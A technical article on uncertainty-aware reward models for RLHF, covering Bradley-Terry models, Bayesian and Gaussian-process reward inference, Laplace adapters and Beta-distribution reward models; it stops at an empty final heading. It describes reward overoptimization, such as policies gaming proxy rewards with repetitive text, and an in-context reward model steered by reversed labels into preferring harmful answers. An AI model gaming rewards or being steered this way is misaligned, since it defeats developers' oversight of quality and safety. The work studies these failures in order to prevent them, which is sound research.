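# Uncertainty-aware reward models: learning reward distributions and ensembles from human preferences

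## Comparisons, reward models and the two kinds of uncertainty

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an AI system's response and returns a number, the reward, which should be high when people would like the response and low when they would not. Developers use reward models to train language models towards goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as being helpful or summarizing well. In this procedure, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, the reward model learns from their comparisons, and the language model learns from the reward model.

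An ordinary reward model outputs a score without any measure of how reliable it is. A score of 2.1 may be based on thousands of similar comparisons or on none. Uncertainty-aware reward models add that measure, for instance as an interval around the score or a probability distribution over the reward.

### From comparisons to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method that most later work follows. OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and many of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so each ranking yields between 6 and 36. The reward model's training data covered about 33,000 prompts.

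The network has a backbone and a head. The backbone is a large pretrained language model, here a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters, without the final layer that predicts words. It turns the prompt and response into a vector z. The head is a small layer that turns z into the reward. In the default design that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, z is the backbone's internal state at the last token (the last fragment of text) and the head is linear.

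What connects scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each item i has a strength $p_i > 0$ and beats item j with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$, with r the reward, turns this into

$$P(y_A \succ y_B \mid x) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

where x is the prompt, $y_A$ and $y_B$ are the responses and σ is the logistic function. Only the difference between rewards counts, so the data leave a constant free, which causes trouble once several models' scores have to be compared. Training maximizes the likelihood of the observed choices. For a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, with reward difference $\Delta = r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)$, the loss and its gradient in the network's parameters θ are

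$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\bigl(1-\sigma(\Delta)\bigr)\bigl(\nabla_\theta r(x,y^+) - \nabla_\theta r(x,y^-)\bigr).$$

The factor $1-\sigma(\Delta)$ is the probability that the model gave to the outcome the rater did not choose. Suppose a model scores response A at 1.2 and response B at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model predicts that a rater will pick A with probability 0.69. If the rater picks A, the loss is 0.37 and the update pushes the two scores apart with weight 0.31. If the rater picks B, the loss is 1.17 and the update pushes the scores together with weight 0.69.

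When many raters compare the same pair and a share q of them prefer A, the average slope of the loss with respect to the reward gap $r_A - r_B$ is $\sigma(r_A - r_B) - q$. The slope is zero when the predicted probability equals q, so a 69 to 31 split gives a gap of 0.8. If the raters are unanimous, no finite gap minimizes the loss, because widening the gap always lowers it a little further. Developers usually make only one pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

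The Thurstone model, which the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927, is the Gaussian counterpart. Both models belong to a family that Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, call random utility: a rater perceives each option's reward plus some random noise, and picks the option with the higher total. Independent noise from the standard Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, gives exactly the Bradley–Terry formula. Independent Gaussian noise with variances $s_A^2$ and $s_B^2$ around means $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ gives

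$$P(y_A \succ y_B \mid x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right),$$

with Φ the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. When both variances match that of the Gumbel noise, about 1.64, a gap of 0.8 yields a probability of 0.67 against Bradley–Terry's 0.69. In ordinary use the two are hard to tell apart. The Gaussian version, though, has a place for a separate variance for every response. Raise $s_A^2$ to 25 and the probability falls to 0.56, with both means where they were. Models that predict a distribution over rewards build on this formula.

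### Two kinds of uncertainty

People who compare the same two responses often choose differently. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual votes in two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and found real disagreement about which response was better in 39% and 24% of pairs, respectively. Carelessness explains only some of the disagreement. When they sorted the disagreements by cause, more than three quarters involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt.

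One prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response lists factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. A rater who wants guidance prefers the long answer, while a rater in a hurry prefers the short one. More votes would give a better estimate of the share of people who prefer each answer, but they would not make the next vote predictable. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however much data one collects.

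Now suppose a prompt is in Quechua and the training data contain no Quechua. (InstructGPT's data were more than 96% English.) People who read Quechua may all find one response clearly better. The reward model still returns two scores, but the training comparisons gave its head no examples of vectors like these. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data, and comparisons by Quechua speakers would reduce it.

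The comparisons have to be the right ones. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a small construction. All training data come from one region, where labels are fair coin flips. In a second region, every label equals a hidden bit. Samples from the first region carry no information about the bit, however many there are, but a single sample from the second reveals it. Languages have more in common than Young's two regions, so English comparisons probably help somewhat with Quechua. Still, a bigger dataset of the same kind can't be relied on to fill its gaps. Young also shows that when a small share η of the samples comes from the neglected region, the uncertainty hardly changes until the dataset has roughly 1/η samples.

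Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic depends on the model. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, stress that neither is absolute, and that adding input features tends to turn aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic. If the reward model also received a description of the rater, it might be able to predict the necklace vote, and the difficulty would then be collecting enough votes from each type of person.

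### What one number leaves out

When a reward model gives two responses the same score, it predicts that a rater is equally likely to prefer either one. This can happen for three reasons. The responses may be equally good, so that raters choose at random. Half the raters may strongly prefer one response and half the other, in which case q is again one half and the loss again drives the score gap to zero. Or the model may have no relevant data, and the scores match by accident. A developer can ignore a near-tie, but a split calls for a decision about whom the system should serve, and a lack of data calls for more labels. Because the gap is zero in all three cases, the developer can't use it to distinguish them. A model without relevant data can just as well produce a gap of 3, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts into 95% confidence.

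Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small reward gap identifies pairs on which raters strongly disagreed. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen pair with strong disagreement has a smaller reward gap than a randomly chosen pair with agreement. Across eight combinations of single-score model and dataset, the AUROC was between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. For one model, which learned to predict averaged ratings on a five-point scale, the average gap was 1.34 points where raters were sharply divided, closer to the 1.57 where they agreed on a winner than to the 0.86 where they agreed on a tie.

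Common labeling practice adds to the problem because many datasets keep only the majority's choice. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that preferences of 0.51 and 0.99 then get the same label. But keeping every vote is not enough, since the Bradley–Terry models that Zhang and colleagues trained on all annotations scored 0.44 and 0.49.

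To isolate ignorance, one needs a range of plausible models instead of a single one. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework from ETH Zurich for comparing uncertainty-aware reward models, sets out the usual way to split the total. Let p be the probability that one plausible model gives to a rater's picking A, and let a bar mark an average over all plausible models. Unpredictability is measured by the entropy $h(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$, which is largest at 0.5. Then

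$$\underbrace{h(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{h(\bar p) - \overline{h(p)}}_{\text{epistemic}} \;+\; \underbrace{\overline{h(p)}}_{\text{aleatoric}}.$$

The epistemic part is the mutual information between the label and the model's parameters, and it is zero when all plausible models make the same prediction. If they all predict 0.5, the total uncertainty is 0.69 nats (the unit of entropy under natural logarithms), all of it aleatoric. If half of them predict 0.95 and the other half 0.05, the average prediction and the total uncertainty are the same as before, but 0.49 nats of the total are epistemic.

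A near-tie between two responses and a split among annotators look the same in comparison labels, because in both cases either response is about equally likely to be chosen. *RewardUQ* notes that plain Bradley–Terry treats the reward as fixed and attributes all the aleatoric noise to the label. Some models make the reward itself random, as Thurstone did, and a split can then appear as a large variance. But fifty-fifty votes on one pair are consistent with equal mean rewards and any variance, so the variance has to be learned from comparisons with other responses or from ratings that record how strongly people feel.

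### Optimizing against an imperfect score

Developers put a finished reward model to work in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model, or policy, draws n responses and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. No further training takes place. In reinforcement learning, the policy's parameters change so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The usual objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the policy as it stood before this stage:

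$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\, r(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the log of how much more probable each is than under the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The coefficient β controls the strength of the KL penalty. The ideal policy is $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Because the reward is in the exponent, small errors in it can greatly distort a response's probability. With β at 0.1, a response that the reward model overrates by half a point becomes about 148 times more likely than it should be, relative to one with a correct score.

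Both methods search for responses that score highly, and a response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. A more extensive search finds more of these overrated responses. At some point the learned reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls, which researchers call reward overoptimization or reward hacking.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Human judgment was too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for it. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 comparisons, and smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from them. The researchers then optimized against the proxies and watched the gold score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b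 as fitted constants, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

Each curve rises to a peak and then falls. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = a/2b$. For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n and equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 6 nats at n = 1,000 and about 10 at n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it at n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b and could be optimized further before the curve fell.

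Random error alone cannot explain the fall. If the score equals quality plus independent Gaussian noise, and quality and noise have equal variance, expected quality rises half as fast as the score and never drops. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike anything in the training data, where the link between score and quality weakens. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps.

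In these experiments, the KL penalty helped no more than stopping early would have, because the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the value of β. According to the paper, this result may be sensitive to the experimental settings. A KL penalty treats every departure from the reference model the same way, whether the reward model has good evidence about the new responses or none.

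How far it is safe to optimize depends on the data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that, in a simplified setting with Gaussian rewards, the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where M is the number of comparisons and K the divergence budget. By this formula, ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats of divergence. They checked the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy under best-of-n, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 57% for a straight line in M. The theorem assumes that developers choose the pairs without any knowledge of the rewards, so it does not establish how much larger the gain could be if they used such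 knowledge.

### Calibration and the purposes of uncertainty

A stated uncertainty is useful only if it is honest. A model is calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that among all pairs to which it assigns 0.7, raters choose the favored response 70% of the time. The standard summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts n predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by their stated probability and computes

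$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{observed frequency in } B_m - \text{average prediction in } B_m\bigr|.$$

If 60 predictions average 0.60 and come true 55% of the time, and 40 average 0.90 and come true 75% of the time, the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.09. The order of the two responses in preference data is arbitrary, so *RewardUQ* enters every pair in both orders. On such a set, a model that always predicts 0.5 has an ECE of zero even though it can't tell which response is better, so the ECE needs to be read alongside a measure of accuracy. The ECE also measures the calibration of the predicted preference, not of the error bar on the reward. A low ECE on familiar prompts is not evidence that the model is well calibrated on prompts in Quechua.

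Researchers want uncertainty estimates from reward models for two purposes. The first is safer optimization. Lowering the reward wherever the model is unsure reduces what the policy can gain from the model's errors, and it restrains the policy where evidence is thin rather than everywhere. The second is cheaper data collection. Human comparisons cost money, and a developer would like to spend it on the pairs that improve the model most. This requires separating the two kinds of uncertainty, because a system that selects the pairs that are hardest to predict will keep sending out the necklace question, and the developer will keep paying for votes that never settle it.

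## Bayesian reward inference, from Gaussian processes to language models

Bayesian inference is the classic way to get a range of plausible reward functions. It begins with a prior, a probability distribution over reward functions before any data arrive. The likelihood of a reward function is the probability it gives to the choices that raters made. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling gives the posterior. Functions that contradict the comparisons lose probability. If two functions differ only on responses that raters never compared, their relative probability stays the same. The posterior's spread at a given response is the epistemic uncertainty about its reward.

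The posterior has no exact formula for comparison data, and a full covariance matrix over billions of network weights is far too large to store. Researchers have therefore limited what they treat as uncertain, starting with functions of a few features, then the last layer of a network, and later small matrices added inside the network.

### A prior over functions

Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, worked out the method for items with known feature vectors, such as houses or documents. Each item a has a hidden value f(a), and the values follow a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of items are jointly Gaussian. The prior mean is zero. The covariance comes from a kernel, a function that measures similarity, for example

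$$k(a,b) = \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{c}{2}\,\lVert a-b\rVert^2\right).$$

With c = 1, the values of two items have covariance 0.61 if the items are one unit apart and 0.01 if they are three units apart. A comparison therefore provides information about items close to the ones compared, but almost none about distant items.

For the raters' choices they used Thurstone's formula with the same noise variance $s^2$ for every item, which statisticians call a probit likelihood. A Gaussian prior times a string of probit factors is no longer Gaussian, so they turned to the Laplace approximation: find the posterior's peak, then fit a Gaussian with the same curvature there. The peak $\hat f$ minimizes

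$$S(f) = -\sum_{k} \log \Phi\!\left(\frac{f(v_k)-f(u_k)}{\sqrt2\, s}\right) + \tfrac12 f^\top K^{-1} f,$$

where $v_k$ is the winner and $u_k$ the loser of comparison k, and K holds the kernel values for all pairs of items. S is convex, so an optimizer cannot get stuck at a wrong minimum. If W is the matrix of second derivatives of the first term at the peak, the approximate posterior is Gaussian with mean $\hat f$ and covariance $(K^{-1}+W)^{-1}$. For a new pair this gives

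$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{2s^2+v}}\right), \qquad v = \mathrm{Var}f(a)+\mathrm{Var}f(b)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}\bigl(f(a),f(b)\bigr).$$

In the denominator, $2s^2$ is the raters' noise and v is the epistemic uncertainty. Suppose s = 1 and the means differ by 0.8. With v = 0 the predicted probability is 0.71, and with v = 6 it drops to 0.61, because a lack of evidence pulls the prediction towards one half.

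Chu and Ghahramani tested the method on five datasets, each with 100 to 1,000 training comparisons and 20,000 test pairs. On three of them, it made significantly fewer errors than a support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time. On data about computer processors, for instance, it got 12.1% of pairs wrong, compared with 15.3% for the support vector machine. They did not check whether the method's stated probabilities were calibrated.

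The computing time grows with the cube of the number of distinct items, and hardly at all with the number of comparisons. That was an advantage in 2005, when a typical problem had many comparisons among a few hundred items. But in language data, most responses appear in only one or two comparisons, so a dataset of 60,000 pairs can contain 120,000 items. The kernel matrix for that many items has 14 billion entries.

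Later, *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* (2022) dropped another part of the design, the single hidden value that ranks every item, so its model can represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) describes further models for several conflicting utilities and for differences too small to notice.

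### Fifteen questions about mini-golf

Gaussian processes work best when there are few features and labels are hard to collect, as is common in robotics. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) uses one to learn what a person wants from a robot. The person watches two motions and picks the better one. The reward of a motion is f(Ψ), where Ψ is a short list of features and f has a Gaussian process prior. The likelihood and Laplace approximation come from Chu and Ghahramani. The paper adds a kernel that forces f to be zero at an arbitrary reference point, which removes the free constant that comparison data always leave.

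The robot also chooses which motions to show, picking the pair whose answer carries the most mutual information about f. This mutual information is the epistemic part of the total uncertainty. Two questions can both have a 50–50 prediction but differ in how much their answers reveal about f. If the posterior is certain of both rewards and they are equal, the answer is pure noise and the information gain is zero. If instead the reward difference has variance 8 and the noise has variance 2, the answer yields about 0.54 bits out of a possible 1. Comparing a motion with itself is the extreme case of the first kind, and Bıyık and colleagues prove that such a question always has the lowest possible information gain.

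In the main experiment, ten people taught a robot arm a version of mini-golf with eight targets. Each person privately assigned the targets scores from 2 to 9. The robot could vary only the speed and angle of its shot, which served as the features. Each person answered 15 questions per method, and five further random questions tested the predictions. The Gaussian process with chosen questions reached an accuracy of 0.74. The same model with random questions reached 0.62, as did a linear reward with chosen questions. With only five test questions per person, these accuracies correspond to 37 and 31 correct answers out of 50. The gap was wider when users rated the final shot on a nine-point scale, with 6.9 for the Gaussian process with chosen questions, 5.1 for the same model with random questions and 3.4 for the linear reward. A linear function always has its maximum at the edge of the allowed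 region, so the linear model could never recommend a target in the middle.

Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that the computation becomes heavy with many features and that someone has to design the features by hand. Hand design works for a golf shot, which two numbers describe well enough, but nobody has a comparable list of features for the quality of an essay.

### Sampling the last layer of a network

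A neural network can learn the features instead, and Bayesian inference can then use them. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) takes this approach with a method called Bayesian Reward Extrapolation, or Bayesian REX. The task was to learn Atari games without access to the game score, using 12 recordings of mediocre play ranked from worst to best, which give 66 pairwise comparisons.

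Earlier Bayesian methods inferred a reward from demonstrations by estimating how well a player pursuing each candidate reward would have played. To evaluate one candidate, they had to train a game-playing agent, which took more than ten hours in these games. The Bradley–Terry likelihood avoids this training because it needs only the total reward the candidate gives to each recording.

Brown and colleagues first trained a network to compress the screen into a vector φ of 64 numbers, using the ranking loss and auxiliary tasks such as predicting the player's next action, reconstructing the image and estimating the time between two frames. They then froze the network and made the reward a linear function of its output, $w \cdot \varphi$. The total reward of a recording is therefore $w \cdot \Phi$, where Φ is the sum of φ over its frames. They compute Φ once per recording, so scoring the recording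 with a new candidate w takes only 64 multiplications.

They sampled from the posterior over w using Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). The algorithm changes the current w slightly at random, rescales it to length one and computes the ratio of the new posterior probability to the old. If the ratio exceeds one, it accepts the change. Otherwise it accepts with a probability equal to the ratio. In the long run, the chain visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Drawing 100,000 samples took about five minutes on a laptop.

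Each sampled w also assigns a value to any policy for playing the game, so the samples give a distribution over that policy's value. The fifth percentile of this distribution serves as a cautious lower bound. Brown and colleagues checked the bound on policies designed to exploit the learned reward. In the game Beam Rider, a player that does nothing survives until the emulator times out after almost 100,000 steps, but scores zero points. Its average predicted return was 102.5, against 57.6 for the best real player in the comparison, so a developer who looked only at the average would have chosen the player that does nothing. Its lower bound was −1,557, against 31.5 for the best real player.

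The bound was less reliable in Breakout, where a policy that scored 401 points got a lower bound of −370, while the do-nothing policy got 1.0. No demonstration had scored above 32, so the successful policy's style of play was unfamiliar, and the posterior left some probability that it was bad. Adding one ranked recording of each policy corrected the bounds to 289 and −13.5. The lower bound penalizes unfamiliar behaviour whether it is good or bad, and distinguishing the two requires further comparisons.

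Policies trained on the average reward over the samples outscored the best demonstration in all five games, and in three of the five they also beat the results of an earlier method with a single reward estimate. But random-walk sampling needs more steps as the number of weights grows. Sampling sixty-four weights is manageable, while the vector z that a large language model produces usually has thousands of entries.

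### The Bayesian linear head

For a language model one can keep the frozen features and replace the sampling with a Laplace approximation. The result is the Bayesian linear head. With z as the backbone's output vector, the reward is $r = \theta^\top z$. The prior on θ is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance $\lambda^{-1} I$, so λ, the prior precision, states how strongly one expects small weights. Write $\delta_i = z_i^+ - z_i^-$ for the feature difference between the preferred and rejected response in comparison i. Up to a constant, the negative log of the posterior is

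$$J(\theta) = \sum_i -\log\sigma(\theta^\top\delta_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

This is the Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty on large weights, and its minimizer $\hat\theta$ gives the point estimate. At the minimum the gradient is zero, so the first term that matters in a Taylor expansion is the quadratic one, $J(\theta) \approx J(\hat\theta) + \tfrac12(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top H(\theta-\hat\theta)$. Differentiating twice gives the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives:

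$$H = \lambda I + \sum_i w_i\,\delta_i\delta_i^\top, \qquad w_i = \sigma(\hat\theta^\top\delta_i)\bigl(1-\sigma(\hat\theta^\top\delta_i)\bigr).$$

The posterior is proportional to $e^{-J}$, which is now approximately a Gaussian with mean $\hat\theta$ and covariance $H^{-1}$. The reward is a linear function of θ, so it is Gaussian as well, with mean and standard deviation

$$r(z) = \hat\theta^\top z, \qquad u(z) = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}.$$

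Each comparison adds precision to $H$ only along its own feature difference. The weight $w_i$ is largest, at one quarter, when the model gives both outcomes equal probability, and it is close to zero when the model gives one outcome a probability near one.

*RewardUQ* uses a simpler version, from work on active learning by Das and colleagues, that sets every weight to 1. The true weights depend on $\hat\theta$, so using them would mean recomputing the whole sum each time new data change $\hat\theta$. Without the weights, a new comparison just adds $\delta\delta^\top$ to the existing matrix.

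Take two features, λ = 1 and three unweighted comparisons that all have the difference (1, 0). Then

$$H = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + 3\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad H^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}\tfrac14&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The uncertainty is 0.5 for the vector (1, 0) and 1 for (0, 1). More comparisons of the same kind help only in the direction they cover:

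| Feature vector z | No comparisons | 3 comparisons | 99 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| (0, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (1, 1) | 1.41 | 1.12 | 1.00 |

The second row corresponds to the Quechua prompt in a mostly English dataset. The value of 1 for (0, 1) comes entirely from the prior. In any direction without evidence, the uncertainty equals the length of z divided by $\sqrt\lambda$, so it depends on the developer's choice of $\lambda$.

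Setting the weights to 1 understates the uncertainty. If the first option won all three comparisons, the fitted weight on the first feature is 0.88 and the true $w_i$ is 0.21. The proper uncertainty for (1, 0) is then 0.79, but the shortcut gives 0.5. Since no $w_i$ exceeds one quarter, the unweighted Hessian counts every comparison as at least four times as informative as it is. Tuning λ and the width of the interval can correct a constant factor, but it can't restore the differences between close and lopsided comparisons. *RewardUQ* also gives a fitting loss that averages over the n comparisons and a Hessian that sums over them. For the two to describe the same posterior, the penalty coefficient in the averaged loss has to be λ/2n.

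Uncertainty about one reward also differs from uncertainty about a choice between two responses. Let response A have features (1, 1) and response B features (0, 1). After the three comparisons, the uncertainties of their rewards are 1.12 and 1.00. The choice depends on the difference between the rewards, which has features (1, 0) and an uncertainty of only 0.5, because the unknown second feature affects both rewards equally. *RewardUQ* builds its bounds on a preference from the top of one response's interval and the bottom of the other's. At one standard deviation, these bounds allow the difference to vary by 2.12 in either direction, about four times the correct 0.5. Two responses to the same prompt probably share many features, so this cancellation should often matter in practice.

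### Laplace approximation over adapters

The linear-head approach ignores uncertainty in every layer below the last. The plain Laplace approximation cannot be extended to the whole network, because even a small reward model with 70 million weights would need a Hessian with about 5 × 10¹⁵ entries. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common parameter-efficient fine-tuning method, offers a compromise between these two approaches. It freezes each large weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank-8 correction, this means training about 66,000 numbers instead of 17 million.

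Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, put a Gaussian posterior on these adapter weights after ordinary training had finished. To get from weights to rewards they approximated the network as linear near the trained weights. If g is the gradient of the reward with respect to the adapter weights and Σ is their posterior covariance, the variance of the reward is

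$$\Lambda(x,y) = g^\top \Sigma\, g .$$

This is the formula for the linear head with g in place of z. A response now counts as unfamiliar when its reward is sensitive to adapter weights that the training comparisons left uncertain, and those weights can be in any layer that has an adapter.

They then lowered each reward by $k\sqrt\Lambda$ or by $k\Lambda$, for several values of k, and tested the result in best-of-n sampling. The proxy reward model had 70 million parameters, the policy 1.4 billion and the gold reward model 7 billion. They drew 12,500 responses for each of 1,000 prompts, which allows a divergence of up to 8.4 nats.

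With the ordinary reward model, the gold reward eventually fell as n grew. The penalized rewards gave clearly better gold scores at large n, and the gap between penalized and plain proxy reward widened with n, as expected if searching more responses finds more unusual ones. The two penalties performed about equally, though the variance penalty may have been slightly better. An ensemble of reward models also scored much higher than the single one, and adding the Laplace penalty improved it further. The paper presents these results as curves, for one very small proxy model. Its conclusion mentions similar gains in reinforcement learning, but its results section covers only best-of-n.

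The penalty is meant to prevent answers that the proxy scores highly but the gold model scores poorly. One policy trained too hard against such a proxy was asked for an example of a company that gives back to its community, and it repeated variations on "ensure compliance and ensure quality" to the end of its answer. The proxy scored the answer 7.1 and the gold model scored it −0.9.

*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) later tested the technique outside reward modeling. It compared Bayesian versions of LoRA on question answering and classification, with backbones of up to 14 billion parameters. The Laplace method gave inconsistent results across datasets, and its memory use grew much faster with model size than that of any other method. Three newer methods did better. BLoB learns a variance for each entry of A during training. ScalaBL learns variances only for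 a vector whose length equals the LoRA rank. TFB adds as much random noise to a trained adapter as it can without hurting accuracy.

Two findings by Samplawski and colleagues limit how much one should expect from any of these methods. The Bayesian methods had better uncertainty scores than ordinary fine-tuning when the training set was small, but the advantage vanished as the training set grew. Temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's scores by one constant fitted on held-out data, was often just as well calibrated. In a reward model, temperature scaling can fix the calibration of predicted preferences, but it leaves best-of-n sampling just as exploitable, because dividing every reward by the same positive number never changes which of the n responses ranks first. Samplawski and colleagues did not test best-of-n sampling.

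### A posterior over the preference itself

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) treats the preference probability p as uncertain, rather than the weights. Its method is variational in-context reward modeling. "In-context" means that the reward model reads example comparisons along with the prompt and responses, and infers from the examples which standard to apply. "Variational" means that the network directly outputs an approximate posterior, which training brings closer to the true one.

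The posterior is a Beta distribution, a standard family for unknown probabilities. For each response the network outputs a utility u and an evidence score e. For responses A and B these combine into a mean μ and a concentration τ:

$$\mu = \sigma(u_A-u_B), \qquad \tau = \log(1+e^{e_A}) + \log(1+e^{e_B}) + 1, \qquad p \sim \mathrm{Beta}\bigl(\mu\tau,\,(1-\mu)\tau\bigr).$$

The mean is the ordinary Bradley–Terry prediction. A large τ concentrates the distribution around it. When A wins the comparison, the loss is

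$$\mathcal L = -\bigl(\psi(\mu\tau) - \psi(\tau)\bigr) + \kappa\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\mathrm{Beta}(\mu\tau,(1-\mu)\tau)\,\big\|\,\mathrm{Beta}(1,1)\bigr).$$

The digamma function ψ is the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. Training needs no sampling because $\psi(\mu\tau)-\psi(\tau)$ is the exact average of log p under the Beta distribution. The second term, with weight κ, penalizes departures from the uniform distribution on [0, 1]. It is unrelated to the KL penalty that keeps a policy near its reference model.

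Plain Bradley–Terry has no finite optimum for a pair on which all raters agree, and this loss does. Let b(p) be the density of the Beta distribution. Against a uniform prior the KL divergence is the average of log b(p), so

$$\mathcal L = \kappa\;\mathbb E_b\bigl[\log b(p) - \log p^{1/\kappa}\bigr].$$

The minimum lies where b(p) is proportional to $p^{1/\kappa}$, which is the Beta distribution with parameters 1 + 1/κ and 1. Its mean and concentration are

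$$\mu^* = \frac{1+1/\kappa}{2+1/\kappa}, \qquad \tau^* = 2 + \frac1\kappa .$$

The loss is lowest at a preference probability of 2/3 when κ = 1 and 11/12 when κ = 0.1, which correspond to reward gaps of 0.69 and 2.40. It treats a single observed win as if 1/κ raters had all made the same choice, starting from a uniform prior. The main version sets κ = 0.1/N, where N is the number of example comparisons. With 16 examples, the best probability rises to 161/162, so the loss restrains the reward gap only slightly.

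The finite optimum, which Hong and colleagues present as protection against overoptimization, is calculated for a single pair with freely adjustable outputs. It also shows a weakness in τ as a measure of ignorance. If a share q of raters prefers A, the same calculation gives a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + q/κ and 1 + (1 − q)/κ, which again sum to 2 + 1/κ. The optimal concentration therefore depends only on the penalty weight and is the same for unanimous and divided pairs. The loss does not train the network to lower τ on inputs unlike its training data, so any such drop is a by-product of how the network generalizes.

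The experiments mostly concern the mean. On RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models score the better of two responses higher, accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example comparison to 70.8% with 64. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model scored 70.2% without any examples. The 0.6-point difference is smaller than the standard deviation of 1.0 across four random draws of examples, and the examples came from the same domains as the test questions. So the method roughly matches a conventional model on fixed preferences.

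Its advantage is that it can change standards without retraining, but this also means that anyone who can choose the examples can change its values. Hong and colleagues reversed a fraction of the labels in the examples and measured how often the model's choices followed the reversal. On moral dilemmas, the average gap between the fraction of labels reversed and the fraction of choices that followed the reversal fell from 0.099 with 8 examples to 0.076 with 64. When they reversed all the labels on tests of safety and helpfulness, the model followed the reversed preference in up to 89% of cases, including when that meant preferring more harmful answers.

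In an ablation on safety data, nearly all of the improvement in calibration came from the KL term, which pulls predictions towards uncertainty. With 32 examples, the calibration error was 0.26 for a Bradley–Terry model trained to read examples, 0.25 for the Beta version without the KL term and 0.10 with it. Hong and colleagues also multiplied utility by evidence to get a reward for training a small model in mathematics. The trained model solved 53.8% of a set of 500 problems, compared with 51.4% when the reward came from a Bradley–Terry model with a different backbone and 50.4% when it came from an exact check of the final answer.

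### How far the features can be trusted

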